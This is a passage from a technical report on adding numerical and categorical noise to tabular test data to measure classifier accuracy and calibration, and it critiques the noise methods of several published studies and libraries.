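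The additive function is easy to correct because YAMLE already calculates each column's mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum on the training split. A tester only has to multiply η by the standard deviation or the range instead of by x. YAMLE numbers the noise levels 0 to 4 in the names of its corruptions but 1 to 5 inside the functions, so the corruption whose name ends in 1 uses the second level. The functions draw from a shared random generator and take no seed of their own, so the tester should save the noised data to disk to give every classifier the same copy.

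The evidence doesn't suggest that these functions produced the results in *Navigating Noise*, even though Ferianc and Rodrigues also co-wrote that study. Ferianc and colleagues state that all the source code for their results is in the study's own repository, which is separate from YAMLE. The noise levels also differ. *Navigating Noise* uses levels of 0.02 to 0.1 for additive noise and 0.04 to 0.2 for multiplicative noise, then multiplies them by a factor chosen for each dataset to limit how often the noise moves a row closer to training rows with a different label. For the Adult dataset the factor is 0.1438, which reduces the strongest additive level to about 0.014.

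Ferianc and colleagues describe their noise as "scaled by the magnitude of the input features". This could mean that they multiply the noise by each value, as YAMLE does, or by a typical magnitude for the column. Anyone reproducing the study's noise would need to check the function in its repository, but YAMLE's code is not evidence of a mistake in the study.

### Independent noise and noise that follows the covariance

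After fixing the scale s, the tester chooses whether errors in different columns are correlated. For independent noise, the tester draws each column's error separately. For covariance-matched noise, the tester draws the errors for a whole row together, so that they have the same correlations as the clean columns. This noise has covariance s²Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data. In both cases, the noise in column j has variance s²σ_j². Khomiakov and Frellsen test both forms.

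To draw covariance-matched noise, the tester finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, draws a vector z of independent standard Gaussian values, and adds s·L·z to the row. Khomiakov and Frellsen write Σ as DRD, where R is the correlation matrix. They define D as a diagonal matrix of variances, but their formulas work only if D contains standard deviations. With variances, an income column with a standard deviation of 20,000 would get noise with a standard deviation of about 126 million at 10 dB.

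The difference between the two forms is clearest in strongly correlated columns. In the earlier example, two columns have a correlation of 0.95, as standardised income before and after tax might, and each again receives noise with variance 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance, (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where μ is the vector of column means, measures how unusual a row is given the correlation. Its expected value for clean rows is the number of columns, here 2. Noise with covariance N increases this expected value by the trace of Σ⁻¹N, the sum of its diagonal entries.

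The clean rows vary mostly along the direction in which both incomes rise together, where the variance is 1.95. The variance is only 0.05 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. Independent noise adds 0.25 to the variance in each direction, so it adds 0.25/1.95 + 0.25/0.05, or about 5.1, to the expected squared distance. Nearly all of this comes from the direction in which clean rows hardly vary. Covariance-matched noise adds 25% of the existing variance in each direction, so it adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the expected squared distance.

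| Noise variance 0.25 per column | Variance added where both rise together | Variance added where one rises and the other falls | Expected squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Covariance-matched | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

Independent noise creates many OOD rows, such as applicants who earn more after tax than before. Covariance-matched noise mostly turns one plausible applicant into another, but it can still affect accuracy more. This can happen when repayment depends on the overall level of income, because covariance-matched noise adds almost twice as much variance to that level as independent noise does. Independent noise reduces accuracy far more when repayment depends on the gap between pre-tax and after-tax income.

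Independent noise is the natural choice for separate faults, such as typing errors in individual fields or instruments that fail independently. Covariance-matched noise is harder to justify as a model of measurement error, because errors rarely have the same correlations as the quantities being measured. It is still useful as a comparison, because if a classifier becomes overconfident under both forms, impossible combinations of values cannot be the only cause.

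### How the number of columns affects the noise

The same value of s adds more total noise to each row when the table has more columns. With d standardised columns, the expected squared length of the noise vector is s²d, so its typical length is s√d. At s = 0.5, the typical length is 1 for 4 columns and 5 for 100 columns. If the tester adds noise to only k of the columns, it is s√k.

A longer noise vector doesn't always make classification harder, because the typical distance between two random rows, √(2d), grows at the same rate as the vector's length. If 100 columns each carry the same evidence about the label, averaging them reduces the noise from s to s/10, since independent errors largely cancel. If a single column determines the label and the classifier ignores the rest, noise in the other 99 has no effect.

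The number of columns matters more for OOD detection. A simple detector might add up the squared standardised values in each row. If the d clean columns are Gaussian and independent, this sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), and noise raises the mean by s²d. At s = 0.5 and d = 4, the mean rises by 1, while the standard deviation is 2.8. At d = 100, the mean rises by 25 and the standard deviation is 14. The detector therefore finds noised rows much more easily in the wider table, even though each column has changed by the same amount.

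To compare tables of different widths, a tester can keep the total length of the noise constant by setting s to a fixed length divided by √d, where d is the number of noised columns. But with a length of 1 and 100 columns, s is only 0.1, which may be too little noise per column to affect the label. Neither a fixed s nor a fixed length makes two tables fully comparable, so a report should give both s and d.

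### Impossible values

Most real columns have a limited range, but Gaussian noise is unbounded and can push values outside it. Suppose applicants' ages have a standard deviation of 13 years and s = 1. The noise then gives a 20-year-old a 6% chance of a negative age and a 44% chance of an age below 18, the minimum for a loan.

Clipping these values to the limit creates an artificial cluster, with 44% of the 20-year-olds in this example recorded as exactly 18. Redrawing each error until the age is valid avoids the cluster but biases the errors upwards. For an applicant who is exactly 18, clipping raises the recorded age by 5 years on average, and redrawing raises it by 10. Adding the noise on a log scale keeps ages positive, but they can still fall below 18.

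Whether to keep impossible values, such as negative ages, should depend on what the deployed system does with them. If the application form rejects anyone under 18, ages below 18 never reach the classifier and the noised copy should not contain them. If nothing checks the field, impossible ages belong in the test. A decision tree usually treats an age of −5 like the youngest ages in its training data, because both fall on the same side of every split, while a linear model extends its trend below zero. Whatever the tester chooses, the report should state what share of values hit a limit, since clipping weakens the noise. If values are clipped, a reference posterior calculated for synthetic data must use the clipped distribution too.

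Adding noise to counts can turn 2 existing loans into 2.3, a value that never appears in the training data, so a sensitive detector can identify the row as artificial. Rounding removes the fraction but may also remove the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2 loans, only about 1% of the counts change after rounding, and at 0.1 practically none do. The tester should therefore report the share of counts that changed alongside s. If that share is too low, the tester can control it more directly by moving a chosen fraction of counts up or down by one.

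Noise can also break exact relationships between columns. If a table contains salary, other income and total income, adding independent noise to all three makes the total wrong in practically every row. When the real system calculates the total, the tester should add noise to the two components and recalculate their sum. Independent noise with standard deviations of 3,000 in salary and 4,000 in other income then produces noise with a standard deviation of 5,000 in the total. When applicants fill in all three fields themselves, totals that don't add up are a realistic fault and can stay. Covariance-matched noise preserves an exact sum without recalculation, because it adds no variance in a direction where the clean data have none. However, an exact sum makes Σ singular, so the standard Cholesky method for finding L may fail, and the tester should use an eigenvalue decomposition instead. Ratios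 such as body mass index still need recalculating.

### Missing values

A missing value should normally stay missing. If the table marks it with NaN ("not a number"), adding noise leaves it unchanged. But some tables use an ordinary number such as −999. Noise might turn this into −1,007, which the preprocessing no longer treats as missing and passes to the classifier as an actual income. The −999s also inflate the column's standard deviation. The tester should convert them to NaN before estimating the scale.

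Many pipelines fill missing values with the column's mean or median. Adding noise before this step affects only the recorded values, as real measurement error would. Adding it afterwards also alters the filled-in values, which nobody measured. Khomiakov and Frellsen avoid this choice by removing data points with missing values. This step and a minimum size requirement excluded 5 of their 190 remaining classification datasets. The rows that are left may differ from the full population, so a tester who does this must also calculate the clean scores on those rows alone.

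Setting a value to zero, as the fifth corruption in YAMLE does, is a poor substitute for making it missing. In an income column with a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, a zero in the original units becomes −2 after standardisation, so the classifier receives a very low income. If the tester sets the value to zero after standardisation, the classifier receives an average income. To test the effect of missing values, the tester should delete entries and let the deployed system handle the gaps as usual.

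## Changing values in categorical columns

A categorical value has no size, so adding a random amount to it makes no sense. Software often stores a column's levels (its possible values) as whole numbers, such as 0 for "salaried", 1 for "self-employed", 2 for "retired" and 3 for "student", but these numbers are arbitrary labels. Adding 0.7 to "self-employed" gives 1.7, which matches no level. A decision tree that splits at 1.5 then treats the person as retired, a program that drops the decimals treats the person as self-employed, and an encoder that looks up 1.7 in its list of levels finds no match.

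Rounding restores valid codes but makes the errors arbitrary. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of salaried applicants become self-employed, but only one in 3.5 million becomes a student, simply because students are coded 3 and salaried applicants 0. Renumbering the levels would change both figures. If the noise is added to one-hot columns instead, it produces fractions that match no category. Kheirandish and colleagues note that most neural-network methods for uncertain inputs assume normally distributed errors, which largely restricts them to continuous columns. For categorical columns, the tester has to replace one valid level with another.

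### The transition matrix

A transition matrix M describes how the tester replaces values. Its entry M_ab is the probability that the noised copy shows level b when the original value was a. Each row of the matrix sums to 1, and the diagonal entry M_aa is the probability that a value of a stays the same. If f_a is the original frequency of level a, then

change rate = Σ_a f_a (1 − M_aa),

new frequency of b = Σ_a f_a M_ab,

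P(original a | recorded b) = f_a M_ab / Σ_c f_c M_cb.

The last formula gives the weights for the reference posterior when the classifier uses only this column. With more columns, f_a must be the frequency of level a among rows with the same values in the other columns. The matrix must also be the same for every class, for the same reason that Gaussian noise must be the same for every class.

As with numerical noise, the tester changes the raw column before any encoding, takes the levels and their frequencies from the clean training data, and saves the noised copy so that every classifier gets the same one.

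### Uniform redraw and redraw from the frequencies

Suppose 70% of a bank's applicants are salaried, 20% self-employed, 8% retired and 2% students, and the replacement probability r is 0.2. In a uniform redraw, each selected value becomes one of the K = 4 levels with equal probability. A quarter of the redraws return the original value, so the change rate is r(1 − 1/K) = 15%. Each level keeps 80% of its old frequency and gains 5 percentage points, which raises the share of students from 2% to 6.6%.

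The tester can instead draw the new value from the column's own frequencies. Most selected values are "salaried" and most redraws return "salaried", so fewer values change. The change rate is r(1 − Σ_a f_a²) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.5368), or about 9.3%. The expected frequencies stay at 70, 20, 8 and 2%.

The two methods have very different effects on the rarest level. After the uniform redraw, only 26% of the applicants recorded as students really are students, compared with 80% after the redraw from the frequencies. Suppose that 80% of salaried applicants repay, 70% of the self-employed, 75% of the retired and 40% of students. A frozen classifier that uses only this column and is perfect on clean data gives a recorded student a 40% probability of repaying, so it predicts default. After the uniform redraw, the correct probability is 68%, and the classifier is wrong on about two thirds of these rows.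 After the redraw from the frequencies, the correct probability is 47%, so default is still the better prediction. In a one-column example like this, redrawing from the frequencies makes the correct probability a simple mixture:

(1 − r) × repayment rate of the recorded level + r × overall repayment rate,

which for students is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 76.8%.

Uniform redraw is useful for testing what happens when rare levels become both more common and less reliable. It also works when the tester knows nothing about the likely errors, because it needs only a list of levels. Redrawing from the frequencies is useful for measuring the effect of lost information alone. Each column's own distribution stays the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from weaker associations with the label and the other columns. However, this method barely affects columns in which one level dominates. If 99% of values are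 "no" and 1% are "yes", a replacement probability of 0.2 changes only 0.4% of the values.

*Stochastic Perturbations of Tabular Features for Non-Deterministic Inference with Automunge* (Teague, 2022) describes noise options in Automunge, an open-source Python library that prepares tables for machine learning. For categorical columns, the default is to select values at random and replace each with a level drawn according to the frequencies in the training data. Teague's formula allows the draw to return the original value, so `flip_prob` is the probability that a value is replaced, not that it changes. For one-hot columns, the library replaces the whole set of zeros and ones, so each row still indicates exactly one level.

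Automunge also offers a true flip for two-valued columns, which always changes the selected value. In a column that is 90% "no" and 10% "yes", a setting of 0.2 changes 20% of the values with a true flip, 10% with a uniform redraw and 3.6% with a redraw from the frequencies. Reports on categorical noise therefore need to give the change rate, which is also the better figure to compare with the strength of numerical noise.

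Teague added noise at prediction time to make predictions vary at random, rather than to test a classifier. He hoped the randomness would improve fairness and protect against adversarial examples, and he kept the noise mild to limit the loss of performance. The default replacement probability is 3% for training data and 1% for test data. At 1%, the employment column would change in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 rows, which is far too little for a stress test. The library's default noise categories, whose names begin with "DP", add noise only to the training data. A tester needs the "DT" categories, which add noise only to the test data. Their pass-through form is the suitable one, because it changes the values and leaves the encoding to the existing pipeline.

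### Shuffling a column

Shuffling randomly reorders the values in a column, so their frequencies stay exactly the same. A full shuffle of the employment column changes 46% of the values and removes all connection between employment and the label. This is useful for testing how much the classifier depends on one column, but it provides only one noise level. For weaker noise, the tester can shuffle values among a random share of the rows. The expected change rate is then almost the same as if the values in those rows were redrawn from the column's frequencies.

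*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for estimating how much each column contributed to a prediction, adds noise to categorical columns by fully shuffling them. Its Gaussian noise has a severity setting that multiplies the column's standard deviation, but its formula for categorical columns has no such setting. At severity 0, numerical columns therefore stay unchanged while categorical columns are still fully shuffled. The categorical formula includes a number of repetitions, but shuffling a column more than once doesn't make the noise stronger. In the algorithm, this number sets how many copies of the data the method shuffles.

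Löfström and colleagues shuffle one column at a time in the calibration set, the labelled data used to correct the classifier's probabilities, and fit a new correction to each altered set. Their experiments therefore don't test how noise affects a frozen classifier, which keeps its original correction. On classification data, they measured computing time and the variance of the column weights, which give no evidence about calibration on noised rows.

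Automunge has a related option called swap noise, which replaces each selected value with one from a randomly chosen row. Teague cautions that on test data the replacements follow the frequencies of the test set, which may differ from those in training, and that the method may not suit a test set with only one or a few rows.

### Neighbouring levels and an "unknown" level

Some categories have a natural order, such as credit grades or levels of education. An assessor is more likely to confuse grade B with grade A or C than with grade F. To imitate this, the tester moves each selected value one level up or down with equal probability. If selected values at the top and bottom levels always move inwards, the change rate equals the replacement probability. If they stay unchanged when a move would take them off the scale, the change rate is lower. For an ordered column with frequencies of 70,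 20, 8 and 2%, it falls from 20% to 12.8%, because most of the values are at one end.

The tester can also replace values with a level called "unknown" to simulate withheld answers or a failed data feed. Unlike the other methods, this one makes the error visible. Any applicant still recorded as a student really is one, so the correct probability for that applicant remains 40%. For an applicant recorded as "unknown", the correct probability based on this column alone is the overall repayment rate of 76.8%. "Unknown" works like the missingness flags of Zhou and colleagues, under which the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

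The robustness suite in *Multi-Agent Debate* combines this kind of noise with random relabelling "under a fixed budget", at several severity levels. Its description omits the size of the budget and the distribution of the new labels, so a reader can't calculate the change rate. The two kinds of noise aren't interchangeable, because a classifier can detect "unknown", while a random label looks like an ordinary value.

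The table compares the methods for a column whose four levels have frequencies of 70, 20, 8 and 2%, with a replacement probability of 0.2. The full shuffle has no replacement probability. The row for neighbouring levels assumes that the levels are ordered and that values at the ends move inwards.

| Method | Change rate | Frequencies afterwards (%) | Values recorded as the rarest level that match the original |
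|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform redraw | 15% | 61 / 21 / 11.4 / 6.6 | 26% |
| Redraw from the frequencies | 9.3% | 70 / 20 / 8 / 2 | 80% |
| Full shuffle | 46% | 70 / 20 / 8 / 2 | 2% |
| Neighbouring level | 20% | 58 / 30.8 / 8.8 / 2.4 | 67% |
| "Unknown" level | 20% | 56 / 16 / 6.4 / 1.6, plus 20 unknown | 100% |

### A matrix estimated from real errors

To test how the classifier would perform with a particular system's errors, a tester should estimate the matrix from those errors. This requires a sample of records whose true values are known, for instance from checking applications against payslips. If 40 of 500 self-employed applicants in the sample were recorded as salaried, the matrix entry for that error is 8%. Entries for rare levels are much less certain. If 3 of 10 students were recorded wrongly, the estimated error rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to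 65%.

The clean test set already contains such errors, so applying the matrix adds a second round. If 10% of the values in a two-valued column are already wrong and the tester flips 10% at random, 18% are wrong afterwards. The flips correct 1% of the values and make another 9% wrong. The tester should describe the result as additional error, not as the system's normal error rate.

Kheirandish and colleagues show how lopsided a real matrix can be. Their tuberculosis data cover 19,252 patients in Moldova. Doctors monitor treatment with smear tests, which are quick and cheap but miss many cases, and with cultures, whose results take about eight weeks. Treating culture as perfect and taking the smear test's error rates from the medical literature gives this matrix:

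| True state | Smear positive | Smear negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 64% | 36% |
| Negative | 2% | 98% |

If 20% of patients are truly positive, then 8.8% of smear results are wrong and 11% of positive results are false. Randomly flipping 8.8% of results would instead make 28% of positive results false. A classifier that treats a positive smear as strong evidence would therefore look far more overconfident under random flipping than under real smear-test errors.

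Kheirandish and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of each prediction twice instead of producing a noised copy. The first calculation treated the smear result as correct, and the second averaged over its possible true values. The two uncertainties tended to be close when a smear error would not change the predicted outcome. A large difference indicated that the prediction might change, but not whether the change would correct it or make it wrong.

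The paper interprets this comparison inconsistently. In one passage, similar values for the two uncertainties indicate that the model is sensitive to smear errors, while in a figure caption and the conclusion they indicate that it is insensitive, which fits the method's definitions. The claim that predictions based on nine months of data are more sensitive than earlier ones appears in the first passage, so it is unreliable.

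### What the encoder does with a changed or unseen level

Most classifiers need an encoder to convert a categorical value such as "student" into numbers, and the choice of encoder affects how much a changed value matters. This choice is even more important when the new value is an unseen level, one that never occurred in the training data, such as "on parental leave".

**One-hot encoding** gives each level its own column. Changing "salaried" to "student" moves the 1 from one column to another, and in logistic regression the log-odds change by the difference between the two columns' coefficients. The encoder in the Python library scikit-learn raises an error for an unseen level by default, but it can be set to ignore unseen levels and put zeros in every column. Many pipelines omit one level's column to avoid redundancy, so zeros in every column already represent that level. If the omitted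 level is "salaried" and "parental leave" is unseen, an applicant on parental leave gets the same encoding as a salaried one.

**Target encoding** replaces each level with the average outcome of its training rows, usually pulled towards the overall average when the level is rare. Ignoring that adjustment, "salaried" becomes 0.80 and "self-employed" becomes 0.70. Changing one into the other therefore changes the encoded value only slightly, while changing "salaried" into "student" halves it. An unseen level usually gets the overall average of 0.768. This is a sensible prediction if employment is the only column, but it lies between the values for "retired" and "salaried", so nothing in the encoded value marks the level as new and there is no reason to expect the classifier's uncertainty to rise.

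An **embedding** is a list of numbers that a neural network learns for each level. A rare level has few training rows, so its embedding may be close to its random starting values. Uniform redraw puts rare levels in more rows, which can cause wrong predictions that a redraw from the frequencies would rarely reveal. An unseen level either makes the code fail or gets an embedding reserved for unknown values. If no training row used the reserved embedding, it still holds its random starting values.

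**Decision trees** respond to a changed level only if the new level falls on the other side of a split. A tree that separates students from everyone else gives the same prediction when "salaried" becomes "retired". If the column contains integer codes and the unseen level gets code 4, the tree groups it with the highest existing codes, here "student". Some tree libraries split on sets of levels instead and may send an unseen level down the branch for missing values or the branch for levels the split does not list.

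For the same applicant on parental leave, one pipeline might stop with an error, a second might predict an 80% chance of repayment, and a third might predict 76.8%. These differences come from preprocessing settings, not from anything the classifiers learned about parental leave. Unseen levels are worth testing because new categories appear in real systems. However, the tester should run this test separately from the other categorical noise and report how the encoder handled the new level. Rejected rows should count as rejections, not as wrong predictions. If the training data already contained many "unknown" values, "unknown" is an ordinary level, and the test mainly measures the classifier rather than the preprocessing.

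For example, *Multi-Agent Debate* uses one-hot or ordinal encoding, depending on the dataset. For models that can't handle missing values, it fills gaps in categorical columns with the most common level and adds a missing-value indicator where applicable. An "unknown" value could therefore reach a detector as a row of zeros, a new code, or the most common level with a missing-value indicator, depending on whether the pipeline treats it as a level or as a gap.

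### Impossible combinations

Changing each column separately can create impossible rows, such as a male patient with a pregnancy code. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are women, 2% of all patients have a pregnancy code, and the tester applies noise to both columns with a replacement probability of 0.2. If the new values are drawn uniformly, about 5.2% of the rows combine "male" with a pregnancy code. If they are drawn according to each column's frequencies, only about 0.4% do, because pregnancy codes are rarely drawn. Two tests with the same replacement probability can therefore contain very different numbers of impossible rows.

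Whether to include contradictory rows in the test depends on the deployed system, as it does for negative ages. If two clerks fill in the two fields and nothing compares the entries, contradictions will occur in practice and the tester should keep them. These rows are also useful for checking whether the classifier's uncertainty rises on strange rows, because they contain evidence that something is wrong. If the system rejects such records, the tester should exclude them. Excluding them also makes sense when measuring the effect of lost information, because accuracy could otherwise fall due to how the classifier handles impossible rows.

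The simplest way to exclude impossible rows is to delete them from the noised copy, but the tester must then recalculate the clean scores on the remaining rows. Redrawing the noise until the row is valid keeps every row but makes some errors rarer. For example, a pregnant woman's recorded sex could change only if her pregnancy code changed too. The tester can also copy sex and pregnancy code together from another row, which keeps those two consistent but may still put a pregnancy code beside an age of 80.

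Automunge has an option that could help here, although Teague proposes it as an untested way to make noise fairer to different groups. The user names a second column, such as sex, and Automunge calculates the replacement frequencies separately within each group in that column. For a pregnancy code, this would mean that male patients only received values found among male patients in the training data. This protection is lost if the tester then changes the sex column independently. One of Teague's examples applies swap noise separately to columns called "Name" and "Sex", which can leave a woman's name beside the sex "male".

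Silva and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on a tree-based classifier, using 1,000 rows whose columns included a network protocol and a connection state. For one attack method, they specified the categorical features and their valid combinations in advance. Methods that ignored the structure of the table moved rows further from the originals. A tester who adds random noise can use a similar list of valid combinations to filter the noised copy.

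Building the list from the training data alone is risky. Ten columns with four levels each have more than a million possible combinations, so most valid ones will be missing from any ordinary training set. Writing down the few rules that experts know are absolute, and treating every other combination as unusual but possible, is safer. If impossible rows remain in the test, the tester should report their share and score them separately, so that readers can check whether a few per cent of the rows produced most of the overconfidence.

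## Choosing noise levels and running the test

A full run applies numerical and categorical noise to the same table at several strengths and scores every classifier on the results. The tester should settle as much as possible before seeing any noised scores, in this order:

1. Fix the classifier, its preprocessing and, for a tabular foundation model, its context.
2. Choose which columns get noise, and of which kind.
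3. Write down a grid of noise levels that includes zero.
4. Draw several noised copies per level, record the seeds and save the copies.
5. Run every classifier on the same copies and save its probabilities for each row.
6. Plot each score against the noise level, with an interval at every point.

Noise level zero catches mistakes in the code. The copies of the data at this level go through the whole noising procedure with no noise added, so their scores should equal the clean scores exactly. If they don't, the code has changed the data in some other way, perhaps by rounding a column or turning a missing value into text. Language models are an exception, because they can answer the same question differently each time. For them, repeated runs at level zero measure how much the scores vary without noise.

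Reusing the same random draws at every noise level within a copy also makes the curve smoother. For a numerical column, the tester multiplies the same z by each value of s. For each value in a categorical column, the tester draws one number between 0 and 1 and one possible replacement, and uses the replacement only if the number is below the replacement probability. At a higher level, the copy then contains the same errors, only larger or more numerous.

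*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a technical report on a tabular foundation model, uses a similar matched design for regression on synthetic tables. Within each matched set, only the noise in the data-generating process changes, so other differences between tables can't explain a change in performance.

### What to tie the levels to

Basing the noise level on a measured error supports the most useful conclusion. In the blood pressure example, noise of 6.2 mmHg imitated hurried readings. If readings in the training data have a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, this is s = 0.34, and a grid of 0, 0.17, 0.34 and 0.69 also covers half and double that noise. The tester can then estimate how overconfident the classifier would become if a clinic started taking hurried readings, provided that real errors resemble the simulated ones. However, this method requires a measured error for every noised column.

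Without such measurements, the tester can raise the noise until accuracy falls by a set amount, such as 5 percentage points. In the earlier example with one numerical column, this happens at about s = 0.72. Calibration is then easier to compare between tables, because accuracy has fallen by the same amount on each. But the tester chose the size of that fall, so they can't also report it as a finding. The tester should set the noise level using a reference classifier on validation data, because if every tested classifier had its own level, those least affected by noise would receive the most of it.

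The tester can also train a second classifier to tell noised rows from clean ones. Each original row should appear only once, either clean or noised, and the second classifier should be scored on rows it was not trained on. The score is the chance that it ranks a random noised row above a random clean one, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. The noise levels at which the score reaches 60%, 75% and 90% give a grid based on how unusual the rows look, which suits tests of OOD behaviour. They don't measure how much evidence for the label is left. For example, if a table's only column holds equally common yes and no values, flipping values leaves its distribution unchanged, so the second classifier stays at 50% however far the tested classifier's accuracy falls.

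A distance between samples can serve the same purpose. *AdapTable* uses the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far test samples are from the training data, and reports that its calibration method applied higher temperatures to samples further away.

Arbitrary steps are the easiest choice. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026), for example, tests image classifiers at all five severity levels of standard collections of corrupted images. Those levels don't correspond to measured faults, but results are comparable because researchers use the same collections. Tables have no such shared collection, so arbitrary steps can show only how the classifiers tested together rank and how their scores change. A reasonable default is s = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, with any measured error marked on the same axis.

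### Matching numerical and categorical noise

The standard deviation of Gaussian noise and the replacement probability of categorical noise have no common unit, so a table with both numeric and categorical columns needs a rule to match them. The rule below, which is original to this report and not a published standard, sets the two levels so that the correlation between clean and noised values is the same in both kinds of column.

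For Gaussian noise, the covariance between clean and noised values is σ², and the noised values have a standard deviation of σ√(1 + s²). Their correlation is therefore 1/√(1 + s²). For a categorical column, take the zeros and ones that mark a single level with frequency f. Redrawing from the column's frequencies with probability r leaves their variance at f(1 − f) and reduces their covariance with the original values to (1 − r)f(1 − f). The correlation is 1 − r for every level, which gives

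r = 1 − 1/√(1 + s²).

The table shows the rule applied to the employment column, whose values have frequencies of 70, 20, 8 and 2%. Its last two columns compare the effect on two one-column classifiers that both start at 84.1% accuracy. One uses the bell-curve column from the earlier example, and the other uses a yes-or-no column with equally common values that matches the label 84.1% of the time.

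| s | Correlation | Matching r | Change rate, employment | Accuracy, numerical column | Accuracy, yes-or-no column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 4.9% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 13.6% | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 25.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |

The accuracies stay within about two points of each other here, but the rule doesn't guarantee this on other tables, because correlation doesn't reflect which values matter for the label. The rule also doesn't apply to a uniform redraw, where the correlation differs between categories. At r = 0.2, the correlation is 0.75 for "salaried" and 0.45 for "student". If the tester clips or rounds numerical values, they should compute the correlation from the noised copy instead of using the formula.

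Perturbations of similar strength can affect a classifier's performance to different degrees. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) used signal-to-noise ratios to set the strength of several perturbations of time series. At similar ratios, Gaussian and Poisson noise were more likely than the others to make the classifier miss anomalies.

### Which columns to noise

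Even a small change rate per column can alter most rows in a table. If ten categorical columns each have a change rate of 10% and change independently, about 65% of rows (1 − 0.9¹⁰) contain at least one altered value. With 30 columns, the figure is 96%. A change rate of 6.7% would leave half the rows in the ten-column table unaltered. Gaussian noise on even one numerical column alters practically every row, unless the tester rounds the values.

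Noising all columns together tests the classifier when the whole record is unreliable. This gives the main curve, but it can't show which column caused a loss. Noising one column at a time does, and it suits a deployment where a single field is known to be faulty. However, it takes 20 times as many runs for a table with 20 columns, and the separate losses don't add up to the joint loss. In the earlier example with three yes-or-no columns, flipping values in one column with probability 0.2 lowers accuracy from 89.6% to 85.8%. Three such losses sum to 11.5 points, but flipping values in all three columns lowers accuracy by 13.8 points, because no clean columns remain to offset the errors.

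Adding noise to only the important columns takes fewer runs and usually produces a clear effect. But which columns are important depends on the classifier. *AdapTable* finds the most important column with XGBoost, a tree-based classifier. Another classifier might rely on a different column and appear robust only because that column received no noise. Strongly correlated columns can also split the importance between them, so that none ranks high. Testers using this method should compute importance rankings for all the classifiers under test on validation data, average them, and not present the result as the effect of noise on the whole table.

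### How many copies to draw

Each point on a curve depends on the rows in the test set and the noise drawn for them. Drawing more noisy copies of the test set averages out the noise but not the choice of rows. In the one-column numerical example with s = 1 and 1,000 test rows, the standard error of accuracy is 1.35 points with one copy, 0.90 with five and 0.79 with twenty, and no number of copies brings it below 0.75. Ten to twenty copies are enough in a case like this, and greater precision requires more test rows.

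The tester can get a 95% interval with a bootstrap. Each round draws rows at random with replacement, keeps all the copies of each row together, and recomputes the score. After about 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Treating five copies of 1,000 rows as 5,000 separate rows would give a standard error of 0.60 points instead of 0.90. This bootstrap fails when one random choice affects every row, such as which column to corrupt. The interval then has to come from the variation between copies, and five copies are too few for that.

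Comparisons between classifiers are more precise when they are tested on the same noisy copy of the data. Suppose two classifiers agree on 94% of the rows in the same example. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points with one shared copy, and would be about 1.6 with separately drawn copies. The tester should compute the confidence interval for the difference directly, since the classifiers' individual intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

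A reader also needs to know what an interval covers. The standard deviations in *Multi-Agent Debate* are taken across both random seeds and datasets, so a wide interval might mean unstable results or simply varied datasets. The paper proposes summarising a corruption curve by the area under it or by its worst point. An average alone can hide a level at which calibration collapses. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives both the average and the maximum calibration error across perturbation levels, for two kinds of neural network on four tables. It replaces values with the column's mean rather than adding random noise. The maximum errors for uncorrected classifiers ranged from 0.012 to 0.863 on a measure based on KL divergence.

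### The six corruptions in *AdapTable*

*AdapTable* (2024) contains an early example of a complete set of corruptions for mixed tables. The paper proposes a method that adjusts predictions to unlabelled test data, but it also reports results for a frozen neural network classifier without this adjustment. The table shows that network's macro F1 score in per cent. F1 combines the share of a class's rows that the classifier correctly identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and macro F1 averages this over the classes.

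| Corruption | Setting | HELOC | Voting | Childhood Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.2 | 77.3 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian | Standard deviation of 0.1 column standard deviations | 33.1 | 76.6 | 47.9 |
| Uniform | Between −0.1 and +0.1 column standard deviations | 33.0 | 76.5 | 47.9 |
| Random drop | Each value redrawn from its training frequencies with probability 0.2 | 31.4 | 72.5 | 47.9 |
| Column drop | Whole columns redrawn, each with probability 0.2 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 47.9 |
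| Numerical | Rows resampled to favour rare values in the most important numerical column | 33.8 | 76.3 | 48.1 |
| Categorical | Rows resampled to favour rare values in the most important categorical column | 32.3 | 85.2 | 48.8 |

The three datasets concern credit repayment, voting in US elections and lead in children's blood. All come from TableShift, so the test rows differ from the training population even before any noise is added. Each score is an average over three repetitions.

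Only the Voting results are informative about noise. On Childhood Lead, the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) is 50%, which is consistent with predicting the common class for every row. Noise can't change such predictions, so the flat scores aren't evidence of robustness. Such a classifier has a macro F1 of p/(1 + p), where p is the frequency of the common class. A score of 47.9% implies that p is about 92%, and the small rises under the last two corruptions would follow if resampling raised p to 93% and 95%. On HELOC, the network scores 38.2% before any noise is added, and methods that predicted only one class scored 30.1%, so noise has little room to lower its score.

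On Voting, Gaussian noise lowers accuracy by 0.7 points and random drop lowers it by 4.8. This doesn't show that the network is more robust to Gaussian noise, because by the matching rule a replacement probability of 0.2 corresponds to s = 0.75, more than seven times the Gaussian setting. Accuracy can rise to 85.2% under the categorical corruption because resampling selects different rows, with their own labels, and changes no values. The last two corruptions therefore simulate a different population rather than noise.

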